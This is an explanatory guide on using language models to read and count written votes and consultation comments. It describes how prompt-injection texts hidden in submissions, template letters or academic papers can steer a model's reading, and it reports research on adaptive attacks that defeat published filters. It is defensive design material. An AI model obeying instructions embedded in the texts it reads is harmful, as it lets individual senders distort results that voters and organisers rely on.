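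The law forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. It also specifies that AI systems do not count as "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rule-making, so agencies do not owe them a hearing or a reply. People may still use AI to help them take part, as long as they do not write much more often than an ordinary person would. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies.

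The law would have given the South Coast agency only limited help. The new offence applies only to false claims made with AI, which CiviClick denies using. If someone used an ordinary mailing program to put stolen names on letters, prosecutors would need another law, such as one against fraud or identity theft. Agencies may also use certain tools to check for AI, but the 20,000 emails were text, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes these tools as detecting AI-generated audio, images and video.

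Oakland Privacy objected that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from people, and that bulk emails can be legitimate. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could classify a real person as an AI and leave their comment out of the record. The final text protects people who use AI to write their own comments, but the parts that define who counts as a person give no procedure for someone wrongly classified as a machine by an agency.

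An organiser can set suspicious submissions aside instead of deleting them, write to the people named and restore any that they confirm sending. Both air districts are considering replacing or supplementing email with a secure web form. A form could send each person a confirmation message as soon as a comment arrives under their name, when they are most likely to remember whether they wrote it.

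## Reading written votes without obeying them

Once the organiser knows who sent each submission, they need to work out which option the sender chose. People often vote in sentences, such as "Thursday, unless the Leeds team can't make it", and a language model can read thousands of these quickly. But senders can also include instructions to the model in their messages. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model ignore such instructions, so the organiser should arrange the count to ensure that senders gain nothing by including them.

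### Reading votes together or one at a time

The simplest design puts every submission into one prompt and asks the model for the totals. This saves tokens because the instructions appear only once. If the instructions take 300 tokens and each of 1,000 votes takes 50, a single prompt needs 50,300 tokens, while a separate prompt for each vote would bring the total to 350,000.

*Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) examines a similar method called *batch prompting*, in which a developer combines many queries into one prompt and gets a numbered answer to each. Each answer should depend only on its own query, but the model sees all the queries at once, so a malicious one can change the answers to the others. In a batch of 1,000 votes, one hostile submission could change how the model reads the other 999, or change the total if the model also adds up the votes.

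The alternative is to have the model read each submission separately. For each one, the software starts a new session without tools and gives the model only the question, the options and that text. The model must answer with one of the listed options, "unclear" if it cannot tell what the voter wants, or "invalid" if the message is not a vote. Ordinary code checks the answer and records anything other than these permitted answers as "unclear".

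*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the general arrangement the *map-reduce pattern*. In the map step, isolated models each process one document. In the reduce step, ordinary code combines the results, or another model does if the results are in a format that cannot carry an instruction.

This design provably limits the damage. The model reads each submission using only that submission's text and the organiser's instructions. An attacker who controls k submissions can't alter the input for the others, so at most k readings can change. Switching one vote from A to B moves the lead by two, so the attacker can move it by at most 2k. In the 520 to 480 vote, one hostile text can at most change the result to 519 to 481.

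A sender whose prompt injection succeeds still gets only the one vote they already had, and could have had the same effect by voting for B. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about an agent that searches files for invoices. A malicious file can trick the model into marking it as an invoice, but the attacker could have got the same result by supplying a real invoice.

### What the guarantee depends on

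The guarantee holds only if the software keeps the submissions separate. Suppose the organiser exports all the emails to one text file, and the software starts a new submission wherever a line begins with "From:". A voter could type ten such lines in one message and be counted as eleven voters. The software should take each message from the mail server or chat service as a separate record, along with the sender's account. The model's answer has no field for a number of votes, so a single submission also can't add several votes to the count.

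The model should pass no free text to later steps. An organiser may want a short reason for each reading, but a hostile submission can influence that reason too, and the attack then reaches any other model that reads it. The software can store the reasons where only people will see them.

Free text can also reach the model through the list of options. In Project Vend, employees proposed the names that others voted on. The model receives the list every time it reads a vote, so an instruction disguised as a proposed name would reach it each time. A person should approve the options before voting opens.

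The model must read each vote without any memory of the others. An agent that keeps notes, or uses earlier votes as examples of how to read later ones, carries one voter's text into the reading of another's vote. The software should also limit the time and length of each reading and record "unclear" when the model exceeds either limit, because a hostile text might otherwise stall the count.

Even with these precautions, one attacker can affect several votes if other people's messages contain the attacker's words. Email replies often include the earlier message, so if someone emails the whole office a text meant to manipulate the model and 30 colleagues vote by replying to it, the model may misread all 30 votes. A campaign could also hide an instruction in a template letter that supporters copy without noticing the instruction. The software should remove quoted messages and any text that a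 person could not see, such as white letters on a white background. A web form with an empty box avoids the quoting problem.

### An experiment with British opinions

*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested what prompt injection does when a model reads several people's opinions together. The data came from a 2023 UK experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which groups of about five people wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and a language model drafted a statement meant to reflect each group's views. Gudiño's team kept 301 questions that began with "Should", tested attacks on 62 and used the other 239 to train a defence.

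The researchers scored each opinion as +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 if it was ambiguous. The average was the group's *net position*. They then made copies of each group's opinions and, in each copy, replaced one person's opinion with an attack text.

The attack had 80 variants, built from 20 texts in five styles: emotional appeals, false authority, invented statistics, direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible. Each variant either told the model to abandon its task or imitated a finished answer followed by a new task, and each pushed either for or against the proposal. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) wrote statements with and without the attacks. The test measured how often the statement kept its original position of agreement, disagreement or ambiguity.

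All three models were vulnerable, and the attacks did the most harm where opinion was evenly split. Texts for or against a proposal worked best on groups that held the opposite view. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, although results varied widely within each style. Attacks also succeeded more often when the change suited the manifestos of the Conservatives and Reform UK than when it suited those of a group of left-wing and pro-independence parties.

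Part of the harm in divided groups comes simply from changing the count. Suppose two people support a proposal, two oppose it and one is undecided. If a text in favour replaces an opponent's opinion, three opinions are for and one is against, so even a faithful summary would change from ambiguous to favourable. The attack also deleted a genuine opinion, which someone who can only submit a message cannot do.

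The researchers then tried three defences in turn. The first used a language model called GPT-OSS-SafeGuard to look for prompt injections and delete them. It flagged 99.31% of the attack texts and none of the genuine opinions. The second replaced each opinion with a label (agree, disagree or ambiguous) and a short list of the person's reasons. Together, the two defences gave uneven gains, and sometimes did worse than no defence when groups were evenly split.

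Only the third defence, which trained the model by rewarding it when its statement matched the group's net position, produced large gains. After this training, attacks for or against a proposal no longer shifted the statements for groups that held the opposite view. The model still often turned balanced opinion into clear agreement or disagreement. The defence could also change statements when there was no attack, usually less than 20% of the time but in more than half of cases for groups with a net position near −0.5.

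Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by the study's lead researcher, extends the attacks to seven models, all still fairly small. It gives these results for Llama 3.1 8B under attack:

| Defence | Statements with the wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Filter | 47.7% |
| Filter and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Filter, structured opinions and a calculator tool | 29.6% |
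| Filter, structured opinions and training | 20.2% |

Almost half the statements were still wrong after the filter had removed more than 99% of the attack texts, so most of the remaining errors must come from the model's difficulty in combining the opinions. Even without an attack, Gudiño and colleagues had found that 56% to 63% of the small models' statements did not match the group's net position. Not all of these mismatches are clear errors, because a statement meant to express common ground may deliberately avoid taking the majority's side. The researchers left the mismatches out when they measured the attacks.

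The models did much better with one opinion at a time. To label the opinions, the researchers trained a small classifier that could only answer "agree", "disagree" or "ambiguous". It matched the labels of a larger model, GPT-4o, on 98% of 600 opinions it had not seen in training. Ordinary code could then have counted the labels.

These experiments tested only small models, so they do not show how often a current leading model would fail. A much larger model may combine five opinions more accurately and resist these attacks. The results also do not show how performance changes with model size, because the small models came from different developers. But the case for reading each vote alone does not depend on the percentages. When submissions share a prompt, each can influence how the model reads the others, and a better model makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

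### Separating the planner from the reader

An organiser may want an agent to do more than count votes, such as answer voters' questions and book the meeting afterwards. The agent then needs tools, and it also has to handle text from strangers.

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. The privileged model takes the organiser's instructions, makes the plan and uses the tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's results under labels, and the privileged model works only with the labels. For example, if a voter asks for a paper ballot, the quarantined model finds the postal address in the message and the software stores it as ADDRESS. The privileged model then tells the printing tool to make an envelope for ADDRESS without seeing the address itself.

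*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this pattern mathematically and finds that an injection cannot add a tool call. It can still change the information that a planned call uses, so a hostile message could supply a false address.

The drawback is that the privileged model cannot base a decision on text it is not allowed to see. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send the privileged model four kinds of answer: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes or no, and a choice from a list approved in advance. None of these has room for an instruction. They also limit the length of any list of answers, because a long list might encode a message.

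They built three agents with and without this restriction and attacked each of them:

| Agent | Tasks completed without the restriction | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

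The scheduling agent is the closest to a vote counter, because votes, like meeting times, fit easily into a list. Its quarantined model read emails and reported the times the other person suggested, using a fixed set of one-hour slots. This restriction did not lower the agent's success rate. The bug-fixing agent's success rate fell by about a third, because bug reports contain details that do not fit into set categories. Comments in a public consultation are more like bug reports.

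Jacob and colleagues point out that their method does not stop a text from deceiving the model that reads it. This does little harm in a vote, because voters can choose their own answers anyway. It matters more when the model has to judge a submission, because the sender has no right to decide the verdict. Gudiño and colleagues cite a 2025 report in *Nature* about academics who hid messages in their papers to manipulate reviews written by language models. Reading each paper separately would not have helped, because the academics wanted better reviews of their own papers. An agent that decides which consultation comments deserve a reply has the same weakness, so a person should check its decisions.

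To report the arguments in a consultation, the organiser can list topics and have the model mark which ones each comment raises. Code then counts the marks and groups the comments for people to read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this approach for product reviews and note that it can miss topics nobody listed. An "other" category that a person reads would catch some of them. If a model writes the summary itself, the guarantee no longer holds, because that model has to read the comments.

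The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes the separation further. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. For example, the policy could allow a choice from voter 17's message to go only into voter 17's record.

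Most vote counts don't need CaMeL. The plan for a count is always the same, so a programmer can write it once without a privileged model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to check how information flows through a program before it runs. CaMeL is better suited to an agent that takes varied requests, such as "count the votes, then email everyone who chose Thursday".

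### Why filters fail against a determined attacker

A filter like the one Gudiño's team used looks almost perfect, but it was tested only against attacks that the researchers had written beforehand. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences.

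In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker tries a text on the system, scores how close it came to working, and writes new versions of the best attempts. Nasr's team automated this in several ways, such as having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising texts. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

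Two of the defences tried to keep the model on its task, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adapted attacks also raised the success rate against a model trained to resist injection from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

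Filters fail largely because a successful attack can look like the routine notes about office procedure that appear in honest messages. A filter strict enough to catch it would also reject many genuine submissions, which in a vote would disenfranchise people. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

These results reflect a very capable attacker. Nasr's team had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the filters, their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A voter usually gets one attempt and no such feedback, but if the organiser uses a publicly available filter, an attacker can practise on a copy. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

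Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, try to make this practice less useful. Their software encloses each message between two markers, drawn at random from a list, and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. If the list has n pairs of markers and the attacker knows them all, then

chance of a successful attack = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × p

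where p is the chance that the attack works even though the attacker guessed the wrong pair. With 100 pairs and p = 5%, the result is 5.95%. In tests with 1,200 prepared attacks on four models, between 1.83% and 8.17% succeeded. As with the filter, however, prepared attacks reveal little about an attacker who adapts.

Even hostile texts that rarely work are dangerous if the model reads all the votes together. Suppose each hostile text has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, and an open poll receives 50 of them. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and one may be enough to change the whole result. If the model reads each vote separately, the same 50 texts change one reading on average.

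A filter can still stop careless attackers, as Nasr and colleagues accept. The organiser should send flagged submissions to a person instead of discarding them.

### When the model misreads an honest vote

A model can misread votes even when nobody attacks it, and the errors can change the result if they affect one side more than the other. Suppose 520 people vote for A and 480 for B. The model misreads 5% of A's votes as B (26 votes) and 1% of B's votes as A (about 5 votes). A's total becomes 520 − 26 + 5 = 499 and B's becomes 480 − 5 + 26 = 501, so B wins even though the model read about 97% of the votes correctly.

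In general,

recorded lead = true lead − 2 × (A's votes misread as B − B's votes misread as A)

If both sides have the same error rate, the errors mostly cancel. At 5%, 26 votes move one way and 24 the other, which reduces the lead from 40 to 36. Chance could make the errors less even, but the probability that they reverse this result is below 1%.

Uneven errors can arise for ordinary reasons. Suppose the question is "Should we cancel the Friday meeting?" A reply of "No, I don't want it any more" begins with "no" but supports cancelling, and votes against cancelling may not cause similar confusion. If one option is popular with people who write in a second language, the model may misread that option's votes more often. The classifier in Gudiño's study had nearly even error rates, about 2.2% for opinions that agreed and 1.9% for those that disagreed. At those rates, A's lead of 40 would fall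 only to about 35, even if every misread vote were counted for the opposite side. But the rates measure how often the classifier differed from GPT-4o, which can also misread opinions.

Allowing the model to answer "unclear" halves each error's effect on the margin. If it had marked the same 31 votes as unclear instead of giving them to the wrong side, A would have led 494 to 475. The organiser would also know which 31 votes to check.

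### Fixed choices, a second reader and confirmation

The best remedy is to collect votes that need no interpretation. A web form or a poll in the chat software can offer a button for each option and a separate comment box that does not affect the count. In an email vote, the organiser can ask people to reply with 1 or 2. Code can then record every reply that contains only a valid number, leaving the model to read the rest. If 900 of the 1,000 voters reply with a number and the others split in the same proportions as before, the 5% and 1% error rates reduce A's lead only from 40 to about 36.

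Where people must vote in their own words, a second reader can check the first. The software records the choice if the two readers agree, and a person decides if they don't. Suppose both readers misread 5% of A's votes and 1% of B's, and their errors are independent. A person then has to read only about 59 of the 1,000 votes, and both readers make the same mistake on only about one.

In practice the errors will not be independent, because two models may both misread the same sarcastic message. Using models from different developers should help more than using the same model twice. A human second reader will make different mistakes from a model, but is slower. Whoever settles the disagreements should follow rules written before the vote and should not know the running total, since a person who knows that B needs three more votes may start reading unclear messages as votes for B.

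Voters are the best judges of what they meant. On a web form, the model can suggest a reading, such as "You chose Thursday", and the voter presses a button to accept or correct it. The button press is the vote, so hostile text or a misreading can affect only the suggestion, which an attentive voter will correct.

When votes arrive by email or chat, the software can send each voter the choice it recorded and a deadline for correcting it. Several details matter:

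- The software should take the choice from the stored record, so that the voter checks the vote that will be counted.
- It should use the contact details on the voter roll, not those in the message.
- The confirmation should use fixed wording and repeat nothing from the voter's message, which might contain a malicious link.
- Voters should correct mistakes by choosing from a list, because the model could misread a second written reply too.

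The confirmation can help even though many people will ignore it. If half of the voters on each side check their recorded choice and correct any mistake, misread votes fall to 13 for A and about 2 for B, and A wins by about 19 votes instead of losing by two. The organiser should record how many people corrected their vote for each option. If 13 of A's voters and only two of B's report a mistake, the model is probably misreading A's supporters more often, and a person should reread all the written votes before the organiser announces a result.

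In a secret ballot, a voter could show an emailed confirmation of their choice to a manager or someone buying votes. The organiser can avoid this by instead showing the choice on screen only until the voter accepts it.

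## Keeping the votes in a ledger and counting them with code

Once a model has turned each submission into a choice, the organiser should store the votes in a *ledger*, a table with one row per vote, and have ordinary code count the rows. The organiser should not ask the same agent for the total, even though it has already seen all the votes.

### Why a model should not state the total

A language model asked for a total produces a plausible number, whether or not it has added anything up. Listing the votes before tallying them helps, but a long tally leaves many chances for a mistake.

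Early votes may also have dropped out of the context window, because many agents replace the older messages in a long conversation with a model-written summary. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI as widely used coding agents that do this. In a vote held over chat, the summary might reduce the morning's votes to "several people prefer Thursday".

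Even when everything fits in the context window, a language model is not naturally suited to counting each person once. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, point out that a model combines information from earlier text largely by taking weighted averages. If the same person's vote appears twice, the second copy usually changes the average, but it should not change the count. The averages of two parts of a conversation also can't always be combined into the average of the whole. For example, 0 and 2 have the same average as a single 1, but adding a 0 to each group gives averages of 2/3 and 1/2. This argument applies to one averaging step and does not prove that a whole model cannot count.

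### How accuracy falls with length

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built *OOLONG*, a benchmark that closely resembles counting written votes. Its synthetic part, Oolong-synth, uses short texts from ten existing collections, such as phone messages that are either spam or genuine. Each text comes with a date and a user number but without its label. The model receives a long list of texts and has to work out the labels and combine them. Some questions ask which label is most common or how many texts have it. Others ask about particular users or how the mix of labels changed after a certain date.

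The researchers wanted to test counting, so they kept the reading easy. They removed every text that two weaker models both mislabelled, which was less than 1% of each collection. Eight collections make up the test, with 50 questions each at every length. A numerical answer earns partial credit:

score = 0.75^(size of the error)

A count off by one therefore scores 75%, and a count off by ten scores about 6%. The benchmark marks all other answers as either right or wrong. The benchmark is more lenient than a vote, where an error of one can change the winner.

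| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

At 50 tokens per vote, 8,000 tokens hold 160 votes and 128,000 hold about 2,560.

Some of the lost points come from missing answers, which are easier to notice than wrong ones. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit while reasoning on 45% of the questions at that length.

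To find out where the errors arose, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label next to each text. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in finding the relevant texts and counting them. Once the labels are in a table, code can do both exactly.

Newer models have the same weakness. Sandlund found that GPT-5.4 scored 72% on documents of 10,000 tokens and 48% on documents of 320,000, although these figures are rough because each length had only 30 questions. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 Oolong questions at 128,000 tokens when it read the text directly. Models released since then may do better, but code would still be cheaper, and anyone could rerun it and get the same total.

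### Splitting the text and counting with code

Several teams have given models software that splits the text, runs code, or does both. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports the original result for *recursive language models*, which use code to divide a text and then call a model on the pieces. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares that method with a coding agent. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) compare Claude Code with their own company's agent, Volt, which has a model label each item separately and then adds up the labels with code.

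| Source | Model | Score reading everything at once | Score with the added software |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Think, But Don't Overthink* | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 56.5 |
| *Recursive Agent Harnesses* | GPT-5 | 59.2 | 64.4 (recursive), 71.8 (coding agent) |
| Ehrlich and Blackman | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6 | 70.3 (Claude Code), 74.8 (Volt) |
| Pham and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64 | 70 to 86 |

The tests used different questions and lengths, so only scores within the same row are comparable. Volt's result also needs some caution because the company tested its own product on public data. Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the data and recalled the labels from memory. The researchers excluded the runs where they saw this, but they could not check the model's answers when it worked alone.

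The software helped in every row, but even 86% is far too low for a vote. One reason is that splitting the text does not help much if models still do the adding. Sandlund trained a small model to hand pieces of a document to copies of itself, which returned their subtotals. It roughly matched GPT-5.4 at 320,000 tokens, scoring 47%, and Sandlund attributes some of its errors to merging the subtotals incorrectly.

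Letting an agent choose its own method is also risky. Pham and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradicted the rest. It succeeded 44% of the time when it read the memos directly, 100% of the time with one agent program and 10% of the time with another. A programmer should therefore write and test the counting code before the vote.

Code is reliable when the records are already in a table. Song and colleagues gave two open models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, 1,200 tasks based on Oolong's records, with the users and labels filled in. A typical task was to decide whether more than 100 different users had reported an error. When each model wrote a program and a computer ran it, every answer was correct. In a related test on 94 tasks short enough for the models to read in full, their best scores without code were 57% and 80%, where guessing would have scored about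 50%.

### What goes in the ledger

The ledger can be a table in any ordinary database. It has one row per vote and also keeps the submissions that did not count, so someone can later check why.

| Column | What it holds | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A random code that stands for the voter | Limits each person to one vote without showing a name |
| Time | When the organiser's server received the submission | Settles the deadline without relying on the sender's clock |
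| Original text | The voter's exact words | Lets a person reread the vote |
| Choice | One of the options, "unclear" or "invalid" | Gives the code something to count |
| Reader | The person, code or exact model version and instructions that read the text | Identifies every vote that a faulty reader handled |
| Status | Counted, replaced, late, unclear or invalid | Determines whether the row enters the total |

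The model supplies only the choice. Code fills in everything else, and the model has no permission to edit the table.

The most important safeguard is a *unique key*, a rule that stops the database from storing the same value twice in a column. Here it applies to the tokens of counted rows:

```sql
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_vote_each
ON ledger (token) WHERE status = 'counted';
```

The unique key is needed because a check in the program can miss duplicates. If two copies of a vote arrive together, the program may check both before it has stored either, find no earlier vote, and count both. The same can happen when the software resends a reading that seemed to have failed. With the unique key, the database rejects the second row however the duplicate arose.

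The organiser also has to announce what happens when someone votes twice. If the last vote counts, people can change their minds or undo a vote that a manager pressured them into, but someone who steals a voting code can replace the owner's vote. If the first vote counts, a thief can't replace a vote already cast, but voters can't correct their mistakes. The organiser should also state that an unclear message does not cancel an earlier clear vote.

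Nobody should edit or delete the text or choice in a row. To correct a misreading, the software adds a new row with the right choice and changes the old row's status to "replaced". A separate log records each addition and change of status, with the time, the reason and the person or program responsible. Ehrlich and Blackman's agent similarly keeps every original message unaltered and treats summaries as disposable copies.

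Their software also asks the model again when an answer has the wrong format, and marks the item as failed after several attempts. Failed readings should stay in the ledger as "unclear", so the organiser can check that every submission the server received has a row.

### Ten submissions and one query

Suppose a company's staff vote on whether to hold the weekly meeting on Tuesday (option 1) or Thursday (option 2). Voting closes at 17:00, and each person's last valid vote counts. Ten submissions arrive, all with valid tokens.

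| Row | Token | Time | Original text | Choice | Reader | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K7 | 09:02 | Tuesday please | Tuesday | Model v1 | Replaced |
| 2 | M3 | 09:05 | 2 | Thursday | Code | Counted |
| 3 | P9 | 09:11 | Thursday works for me | Thursday | Model v1 | Replaced |
| 4 | B4 | 09:40 | Thursday. My 40 colleagues in accounts want it too | Thursday | Model v1 | Counted |
| 5 | T1 | 10:15 | Either is fine | Unclear | Model v1 | Unclear |
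| 6 | P9 | 11:30 | Changed my mind, Tuesday | Tuesday | Model v1 | Counted |
| 7 | D8 | 13:20 | Tuesday, if I must | Tuesday | Model v1 | Counted |
| 8 | K7 | 14:05 | Tuesday please | Tuesday | Model v1 | Counted |
| 9 | H2 | 16:58 | 1 | Tuesday | Code | Counted |
| 10 | W5 | 17:06 | Thursday! | – | – | Late |

K7 sent the same vote twice, so row 8 replaced row 1 and the total did not change. P9 switched from Thursday to Tuesday. W5 missed the deadline by six minutes, so the software did not send that vote to the model. B4 claimed to speak for 40 colleagues, but the code counted only one vote from B4.

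This query produces the total:

```sql
SELECT choice, COUNT(*) AS votes
FROM ledger
WHERE status = 'counted'
GROUP BY choice;
```

The code selects the counted rows, groups them by choice and counts each group. The result is four votes for Tuesday and two for Thursday. An agent that added up everything in the messages would have announced Thursday as the winner by 44 to 5.

Code should also insert the numbers into the announcement. If a model writes the surrounding text, the code can check every number in the draft against the query's result before publication.

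### When one message claims many votes

A claimed total counts for nothing without the individual votes or a valid *proxy* for each one. A proxy is permission for one person to cast another's vote. For any submission,

votes recorded = the sender's own vote + the number of valid proxies used

A proxy is valid only if the absent voter registered it before the deadline, using their own account or voting code. It must name the person who will vote and the question it covers. The software enters each proxy vote as a separate row under the absent voter's token, so the unique key also stops anyone from voting both in person and by proxy. If someone who gave a proxy also votes directly, their own vote should count instead of the proxy vote, even if the proxy vote arrives later.

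If three of B4's colleagues had registered proxies with B4, the ledger would have gained three rows and Thursday would have won by five votes to four. The other 37 colleagues would still have had no vote recorded. The agent can use a fixed reply to tell B4 that one vote was recorded and that colleagues can vote with their own codes until 17:00.

Even if the accounts team held a show of hands, the organiser cannot tell who was absent or who raised a hand because the manager was watching. Forwarded emails are little better, because whoever forwards them can edit the text. Some people will lose their vote under this rule because they trusted a colleague to vote for them, so the invitation should explain the rule clearly.

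### Averaging polls that may be invented

An agent that averages published opinion polls has to rely on claimed totals, because pollsters do not publish lists of respondents for others to check. In August 2026 a supposed polling firm, Median Strategies, admitted that it had invented its results. The Daily Beast's *Polling Firm Reveals Bonkers Reason for Shutdown* describes a fake poll that put Karen Bass almost 12 points ahead in the Los Angeles mayoral race. Her campaign promoted the poll and later deleted the post. Another fake poll put Francesca Hong more than 20 points ahead in the race for governor of Wisconsin, shortly before she narrowly lost to David Crowley. The firm then withdrew all its polls and called the project a social experiment.

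The Los Angeles poll claimed 560 respondents and a margin of error of 4.1%. The two numbers are consistent, since 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 560) is 4.1%, but anyone can do that calculation. An agent that checked only for consistency would have accepted the poll. The firm's history did contain warning signs. The firm had started posting on social media on 9 August, had about 20 followers, and never answered a reporter's requests to interview its head of polling.

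A second case, in October, showed that closer checks can fail too. Wedgewood Polling, which had published surveys since June, admitted to fabricating data. According to ETV Bharat's *Fake Poll On US Midterm Elections Spooks Media Houses, Politicians* (2026), the New York Times had listed 15 of the firm's polls after it answered detailed questions about its staff, methods and funding. The poll-tracking site FiftyPlusOne had confirmed that one of the two people named by the firm had worked in polling. PJ Media's *A Pollster Just Admitted Faking Its Numbers, and The Fallout Is Huge!* (2026) quotes a statement in which FiftyPlusOne says Wedgewood also sent it raw survey data that turned out to be fraudulent.

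Individual records are therefore useful only if someone can trace them to real people. FiftyPlusOne confirmed its suspicions by running its own survey in Mississippi on the platform that Wedgewood claimed to use. A cheaper check would be to contact the platform, using details that did not come from the pollster, and ask whether it had carried out the survey.

The agent should keep a ledger of polls, with the pollster, client, dates, sample size, result, original page and status of each. A few rules help:

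- A poll gets one row, however many news sites repeat it.
- Only the latest poll from each pollster enters the average, so a firm cannot gain influence by publishing more often.
- A new pollster's results stay out of the average until someone outside the firm confirms that the fieldwork took place.
- If a pollster withdraws a poll, its status changes and the code recalculates the average.

Using the median instead of the mean limits the effect of one wildly false poll, but gives less protection against a forger who stays close to the other polls. The forecaster Nate Silver said that Wedgewood's results were only about one point more favourable to Democrats than the consensus. In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *Polling Group Trusted by Mainstream Outlets Admits Its Polls Were Fake* (2026), he says the Democrat's lead in Michigan fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points when he removed Wedgewood's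 polls, partly because he also added a new poll.

### Summarising opinions without losing the minority

The organiser of a consultation may want a written summary of what people said. A model that reads everything and then writes the summary can easily misjudge how many people hold each view. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tested models with four-option multiple-choice questions about 94 complete online discussions. On questions about how positions or roles were distributed across a discussion, Claude Opus 4.7 got 49% right, or 53% when told to reason step by step. Five human readers averaged 72% across all question types, so the task is hard for people too.

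*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined how well summaries represent the people who took part. The researchers asked 300 Americans for a written opinion on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models wrote 750 summaries from sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

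The researchers trained a smaller model on these ratings to act as an automatic judge, then used it to assess summaries by 18 language models. They found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority positions and that the order of the opinions also introduced bias.

The judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model tested, but it leaves a lot of room for error. The finding is a good reason to protect minority views in a summary, but it is weaker evidence of how much a particular summary leaves out.

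The organiser can protect minority views by calculating the shares from the ledger before a model writes the summary. Suppose 500 people comment on a plan to close a street to cars, and the ledger shows 310 in favour (62%), 140 against (28%) and 50 who want to close it only at weekends (10%). A model that read all the comments together might write that most people support the closure but some have concerns, which would leave out the weekend proposal.

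The software can give each group's comments to the model in a separate session, in random order, and ask it to describe that group's reasons. Code then adds the numbers to these paragraphs and joins them. The organiser should decide beforehand how large a group must be to get its own paragraph, for example 5% of the people commenting, and have a person read the comments from smaller groups. The summary should say "62% of the 500 people who commented", not "62% of residents".

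A hostile comment can still distort the paragraph about its own group. The organiser can check for this by asking some members of each group to rate how well their paragraph represents their view. If raters from the 50 people who want weekend closures give much lower ratings than raters from the 310 supporters, a person should rewrite the weekend-closure paragraph from the original comments.

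## Publishing a result that others can verify

An organiser who uses code to count the votes in a ledger can rerun the count and get the same total, but the voters still have to trust the organiser that the ledger contains the votes they cast. To convince them, the organiser has to publish something they can check themselves.

### A public list of votes

The simplest method is to give each voter a random receipt code when the software records their vote. After voting closes, the organiser publishes a table of every code and the choice recorded with it. Voters can look up their own codes, and anyone can add up the choices. *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) notes that a public list of votes requires no trust in election officials but offers no privacy.

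The list works even if few people look at it. Suppose someone alters 60 votes and 5% of voters check their codes. Each altered vote has a 95% chance of belonging to a person who doesn't check, so the chance that nobody notices is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. In general,

chance that nobody notices = (1 − share who check)^(votes altered)

A close result needs more checking because an attacker can reverse it by altering fewer votes.

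| Result before tampering | Votes an attacker must alter | Chance that nobody notices if 5% check | Share who must check for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 19 | 2 | 90% | 78% |
| 520 to 480 | 21 | 34% | 13% |
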